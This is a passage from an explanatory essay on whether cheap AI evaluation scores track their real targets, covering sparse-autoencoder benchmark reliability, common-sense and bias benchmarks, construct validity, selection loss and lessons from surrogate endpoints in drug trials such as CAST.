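Most of the measures are steady enough to rely on a single run, but TPP is not. At its standard setting, which removes 10 features, the average score was 0.025. To be told apart, two scores must differ by about 0.039, which is more than the average score.

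A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin damaged another autoencoder by shuffling its directions, so that features were active at the right times but pointed the wrong way. The sparse probing score hardly changed (from 0.858 to 0.857), and the scores for sae-probes and automated interpretation stayed the same, because these three measures depend only on when features are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero, so one of the noisier measures detected a fault that three steadier ones missed.

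An autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active features, scored 0.744 on sparse probing. An autoencoder that has learned nothing can therefore get a score that looks respectable.

### Scores that fell during training

Chanin next trained four very different autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Scores for reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement improved as training went on. But when the test removed 500 features, SCR and TPP scores were better early in training than at the end.

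The decline depends on how many features the test removes. TPP rose for all four autoencoders when the test removed 10 or fewer features and fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four at 50 or more, and for two of them at its standard setting of 10.

A falling score may mean that the autoencoder is getting worse at keeping concepts apart, although Chanin takes it as a sign of a bad measure. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and SAEBench had shown that these can improve while other qualities suffer. Finding out which explanation is right requires autoencoders whose quality is known in some other way.

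For this, Chanin made artificial activations by adding together a few of 16,384 known directions at a time. Some directions could be active only when a broader one was, just as an animal can be a pig only if it is a mammal. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on this data and measured their true quality by how closely their directions matched the known ones and by how accurately their features detected when the known ones were active. The table gives rank correlations for known features that the autoencoders had room to learn.

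| Measure | Features used or removed | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

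For SCR with 500 features removed, the two lines of evidence agree, since the score fell during training and better autoencoders got lower scores. TPP with 500 features removed is harder to judge because its score fell during training, but higher scores went with better directions on the artificial data. At TPP's standard setting, the score had no relationship with correct directions and a negative relationship with correct activity.

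SCR had a seemingly acceptable correlation of 0.65 at its standard setting, but it scored a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the known directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variants of the artificial data, its correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders.

Sparse probing did best overall, but its scores can bunch near the maximum even when autoencoders differ in how closely they match the true directions. With 16 features, nearly all the trained autoencoders identified single known features more than 99% of the time, while the average cosine between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

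Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. This slightly weakens SAEBench's case against reconstruction error, because they were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best, but the other three still support that case.

### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Developers mostly compare small changes to one design, so Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed in a single setting, each three times from different random starting points. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the variant and how much from the starting point or the moment of scoring.

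Only seven scores reliably separated the variants. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL disentanglement and two versions of sae-probes. The scores that best distinguished similar autoencoders were therefore mostly of the kind that SAEBench had found to be a poor guide to anything else. For nine scores, each of the three training runs produced a different winner, but with four variants, this would happen by chance 38% of the time for any given score. Some scores may also have failed to separate the variants because the variants were equally good at what those scores test.

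The measures agreed moderately on very different autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between pairs of scores. On similar autoencoders, the average was 0.08. A drop is expected when the systems are more alike but the errors stay the same size. Each average comes from rankings of only four autoencoders.

The comparisons during training all used Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin trained each of the four very different autoencoders only once. A larger doubt is whether the artificial data resemble a real language model's activations. The data are based on the assumption that those activations are sums of separate directions, with a few active at a time. Nobody can check how close the resemblance is, because nobody knows a real model's true features. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so Chanin couldn't test them on the artificial data.

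Recovering all the true features would not show that an autoencoder is useful, because it could still be worse than logistic regression at finding what its user is looking for.

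## How can one check that a cheap test still tracks its target?

The most direct check is to measure the target on some of the systems under comparison and see whether the cheap scores would have led to good choices. It takes five steps:

1. State the decision that the score will inform.
2. Measure the target on a sample of the systems that are actually in the running.
3. Repeat both measurements to find out how much they vary by chance.
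4. Compare score and target within families of similar systems, as well as across all of them.
5. Repeat the comparison after people have worked to raise the score.

### Start with the decision

Psychologists have long studied when a test score justifies a conclusion, a subject called validity theory. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this theory to machine learning. It treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, along with the assumptions that conclusion needs, so the same scores can justify one decision but not another.

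One of their examples is ImageNet, a test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also carried over well to other image tests. A developer can therefore rely on the ImageNet ranking to choose the best available model, but not on the ImageNet error rate to judge whether that model makes few enough mistakes for a particular product, because that rate may be much too low.

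### Measuring the target

Criterion validity, which Chiu and colleagues and others tested for word similarity, is the kind of validity that matters most for choosing a system. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked it for four popular tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They scored 23 language models from six families on these tests and on eight tasks that require unstated background knowledge.

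The common-sense scores had consistently positive correlations with only two of the tasks, False Beliefs (about what people wrongly believe) and TRIP (about the physical consequences of actions). Across all the comparisons, a model's rank on a common-sense test differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference among 23 models would be about 7.7 places.

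The eight tasks were themselves multiple-choice tests, so this study compares cheap tests with other fairly cheap ones. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that what matters in practice is whether people learn, decide or work better with a system. It describes 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering in which systems with strong benchmark scores often were not reliably useful. These cases can't show how common such failures are, but they are a good reason to measure the final outcome in at least part of the sample.

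Random error in either measurement makes a test look worse than it is. One of Gevers and Daelemans's tasks, CEI, had only 31 questions. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 points, so its rank depends partly on luck. Repeated measurements show how much this matters. If the reliability of a measurement is the correlation between two runs of it on the same systems, then:

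observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of target)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.9 for the score but only 0.5 for the target, the observed correlation will be about 0.54. A researcher who saw only that number might reject a good test because the target was measured noisily. If a test gives the same answers on every run, researchers can estimate its reliability by splitting its questions into two halves and comparing the results, though the estimate is for a test half as long.

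Repeat runs also show which differences between two systems are likely to be real. If each system's score has a standard deviation of *s* from run to run, two systems scored once each must differ by about 2.8*s* for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Chanin's thresholds for sparse autoencoders, for example, ranged from very small to almost as large as the average score.

### Similar systems and different ones

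A correlation across all systems can hide the opposite pattern among similar ones. Here is an invented example with two families of three models each:

| | Cheap score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 40, 41, 42 | 32, 31, 30 |
| Large models | 60, 61, 62 | 52, 51, 50 |

Across all six models the correlation is 0.99, but within each family it is −1. Someone choosing between a small model and a large one can therefore use the cheap test, but someone who has already settled on the large family would do better to pick the model with the lowest score. One has to specify the decision before checking the test, because the decision determines which correlation is relevant.

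To account for model families, Gevers and Daelemans first adjusted the correlations for family, model size and scores on tests unrelated to common sense. None of the adjusted correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence against the tests, because with 23 models and so many adjustments, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant even without that correction.

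They then trained a simple formula on five model families and used it to predict results for the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. They measured its success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For accuracy on False Beliefs, adding the common-sense scores to model size and the unrelated tests raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For CEI and a sarcasm task, it was always negative. A developer about to test a new family of models needs this kind of evidence, although six families is a small sample.

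### How many systems does a check need?

The method for estimating the uncertainty of a similarity score also works for the correlation between a cheap test and its target, with systems in place of word pairs. The table shows the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6.

| Systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 (as in Chiu and colleagues' study) | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 23 (as in Gevers and Daelemans's) | 0.25 to 0.81 |
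| 60 (as in Rogers and colleagues') | 0.41 to 0.74 |
| 160 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.6 across nine systems could come from a nearly perfect test or a useless one. The same correlation across sixty systems is enough to show that the test has some value. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many systems.

These figures assume that the systems are independent, but several sizes of one model are not. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, allowed for this by resampling whole model families. A program repeatedly draws families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the correlation each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. If most of a correlation comes from one family, the interval will be wide, however many models there are.

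### What a wrong choice costs

Selection loss is the difference in target score between the best system and the one that the test picks. It directly measures how much worse off someone is for trusting the test. The nine embeddings that Chiu and colleagues trained show how selection loss differs from a correlation. The table gives the loss in chunking score for five of their word lists. The last column averages the loss over each list's three highest-scoring embeddings instead of using only the top one.

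| Word list | ρ with chunking | Window picked | Chunking score | Selection loss | Average loss, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.914 | 0 | 0.005 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.906 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Rare Word | −0.42 | 5 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| *Random pick* | – | – | *0.891* | *0.023* | *0.023* |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | 25 | 0.869 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| YP-130 | −0.82 | 30 | 0.860 | 0.054 | 0.046 |

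Choosing by WordSim-353 gives roughly twice the selection loss of choosing at random. A correlation of −0.90 shows that something is wrong, but not whether the mistake lowers the task score by half a point or twenty. Selection loss is measured in the task's own units, so a developer can weigh it against the cost of measuring the target.

Correlation and selection loss can also disagree. Rare Word has a negative correlation with chunking, but its top-scoring embedding does much better on chunking than a randomly chosen one, and about as well as the top-scoring embedding on MTurk-771, whose correlation is positive. YP-130's correlation is slightly less negative than WordSim-353's, but its top-scoring embedding does worse. The measures can disagree because correlation depends on the order of all nine embeddings, including those nobody would choose, while selection loss depends only on the top-scoring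 one.

That makes selection loss sensitive to luck. Rare Word's top three embeddings have windows of 5, 4 and 30, and the one with a window of 30 is the worst of all for chunking. Averaged over the top three, Rare Word does no better than chance, while MTurk-771 still does well. With a small sample, it is safer to report this average, or to repeat the selection on many random subsets of the questions, than to rely on a single pick.

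### When the target is an abstract ability

When developers say that a model is good at reasoning, or unbiased, no single task can settle whether this is true. Tests of such qualities need construct validity, which psychologists check in two ways. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

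Desai and colleagues looked for both patterns in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. Among the remaining 48, reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Safety tests with the same label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all.

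Neither result proves that the tests are bad. Bias may be several different things, and tests of different things needn't agree. Desai and colleagues didn't control for the models' general strength, which may explain much of the agreement between tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Their evidence about single benchmarks is stronger. BBQ, a test of bias, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. When companies release a model, BBQ is often the only bias result they report.

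Researchers disagree about what an ability such as reasoning would be in a language model. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three views from psychology:

- Borsboom holds that the ability must really exist and cause the test scores.
- Messick and Kane ask only whether there is enough evidence for the conclusions people draw from the scores.
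- Cronbach and Meehl define an ability by its place in a network of expected relations. Reasoning, for example, should go with working memory but have little to do with emotional intelligence.

Freiesleben prefers the third view because it gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring proof that some part of the model does the reasoning. The network would initially come from the psychology of human abilities. Freiesleben acknowledges that this is a large assumption, since abilities that go together in people may not do so in models. If the scores don't fit the network, either the tests or the network could be wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

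*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) treats abilities as hidden factors that a statistical model can estimate from many scores. Kearns argues that the factors found in earlier attempts mostly reflected model size. Kearns's statistical model lets size affect abilities and abilities affect scores, and it allows for measurement error. It predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size.

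A developer who wants a model for a known task can ignore this dispute and just measure performance on that task. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to claim that a model reasons well and expects this to hold for tasks that nobody has tried.

### Lessons from drug trials

Medical researchers face the same problem with more at stake. It can take years to find out whether a drug helps people live longer, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, a quicker result that stands in for the one patients care about. Blood pressure is a successful example. Trials had shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug for high blood pressure only had to be shown to lower it (Ellenberg, 1993, *Surrogate endpoints*).

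Irregular heartbeats seemed to be another good surrogate. Heart-attack survivors who had them were more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs could suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the irregular heartbeats in 1,727 of them, and the trial randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

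The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records 56 deaths among the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide over an average of ten months, compared with 22 among the 725 on placebo. The drugs had the intended effect on the surrogate but multiplied the death rate by about 2.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

The original correlation was real, but it came from comparing patients with each other, so it didn't show what would happen to a patient whose heartbeat a drug had changed. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the general problem, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A treatment can do harm even when it improves a surrogate that is itself good for patients on average.

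A few months before the CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict rule in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In CAST, if the irregular heartbeats had captured everything the drugs did, patients on the drugs should have died less often, not more.

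The rule makes the fifth step of the procedure precise. If systems have the same score, knowing how they got it should not help a researcher predict the target. For instance, a researcher could take the random vectors that Attract-Repel improved with a dictionary, find text-trained vectors with the same SimLex-999 score, and compare how well a tagger or a sentiment classifier works with each. If the dictionary vectors do consistently worse, the score means something different for them.

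*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. Later methods estimate how good a surrogate is instead of requiring it to be perfect. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that these methods use two kinds of correlation. At the individual level, patients with better surrogate results should have better outcomes, and at the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more should improve the outcome more. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that agencies deciding which treatments to pay for give most weight to the trial-level correlation.

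Most checks of AI tests are of the first kind, which show whether systems with higher scores do better on the target. People who tune a system need the second kind, which show whether *changes* that raise the score also improve the target. Chiu and colleagues' experiment shows this for one kind of change, a wider context window.

*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85. By the formula for intervals above, an observed correlation of 0.95 would meet this standard with 15 independent trials, but one of 0.90 would need 86. According to the same article, researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug. For embeddings,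 that would mean separate checks for changing the window and for adding a dictionary.

The result of a failed check may also not hold beyond the cases studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the CAST result to many kinds of heart patients whom the trial hadn't studied.

Medicine has better methods than AI for checking its proxies, but often doesn't use them. Emory University reports that Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for combined analyses of trials to support 37 surrogates that the US Food and Drug Administration lists for 32 chronic diseases. They found none for 59% of the surrogates, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*.

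### Secret questions, more tests or regular audits

Organisers can keep a test's questions secret or replace them regularly, so that developers can't train on them. The ImageNet results suggest that this may change rankings very little. Researchers had tuned models on the same images for years, yet the models kept their order on new images, and Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores to slight differences in the images rather than to tuning. New questions are more useful for estimating a model's absolute performance or for detecting a model whose developer trained it on the answers.

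Keeping the questions secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and they depend on the organisers to run the test and publish the results, as RTEB's users found. Replacing the questions makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's, unless the organisers also run some older models on the new questions.

Improving a test's questions doesn't necessarily help either. Gevers and Daelemans compared each common-sense test with a later version that had been cleaned up or reworded. Three of the four later versions ranked the models much as the originals did. The fourth, WinoWhat, which Gevers and Daelemans had helped to make, ranked them differently. But its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Cleaning up a test can remove errors and shortcuts, but the test may still measure something the task doesn't need.

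Using several tests works if their errors differ. Suppose *k* tests each have a correlation of *r* with the target and *c* with each other. The correlation between their average and the target is:

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Four tests with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.25 reach 0.76 together. If *c* is 0.8, they reach only 0.54, hardly better than one test.

Tests that look different can share errors. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by a language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Four multiple-choice tests may therefore add little to what one shows. A better set would combine a multiple-choice test with one that a program checks and one that people mark. Running many benchmarks also takes a lot of computing time, about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors for Desai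 and colleagues. They published the scores, however, so the makers of a new benchmark can compare it with the old ones by running only their own.

The remaining option is to keep using the cheap test and measure the target from time to time. Weir and Taylor recommend something similar for medicine. Regulators would provisionally approve a drug based on a surrogate outcome, then reassess it once a trial has measured the final outcome. For AI systems, the sensible times to measure the target are when developers change their training methods or when scores rise unusually fast.

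An audit should include the highest scorers, because selection tends to favour systems whose scores are too high by chance. It should also include some systems chosen at random, because the narrow range of scores among top scorers lowers the correlation between test and target even if the test works well. Audits take the most work of these remedies, since measuring the target usually takes people's time, but only an audit would show that a test had never measured the right thing.

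### When a cheap test is good enough

Using a cheap test to discard clear failures, such as random projection in Schnabel and colleagues' comparison, requires the least evidence that the test tracks its target. But the gap in scores has to be large. Among Chiu and colleagues' nine embeddings, the lowest WordSim-353 score was only 0.08 below the highest, and the embedding with that lowest score was the best for chunking.

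Cheap tests can also produce a shortlist, like the top seven or eight models in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. If a shortlist of eight from another 50 models also included the best one, a developer could fine-tune only those eight, avoiding 84% of the work, and then choose among them by their performance on the target itself.

When the options perform about equally well, as three embeddings did on some of Rogers and colleagues' tasks, a developer could choose among them with any test, or none, and lose very little.
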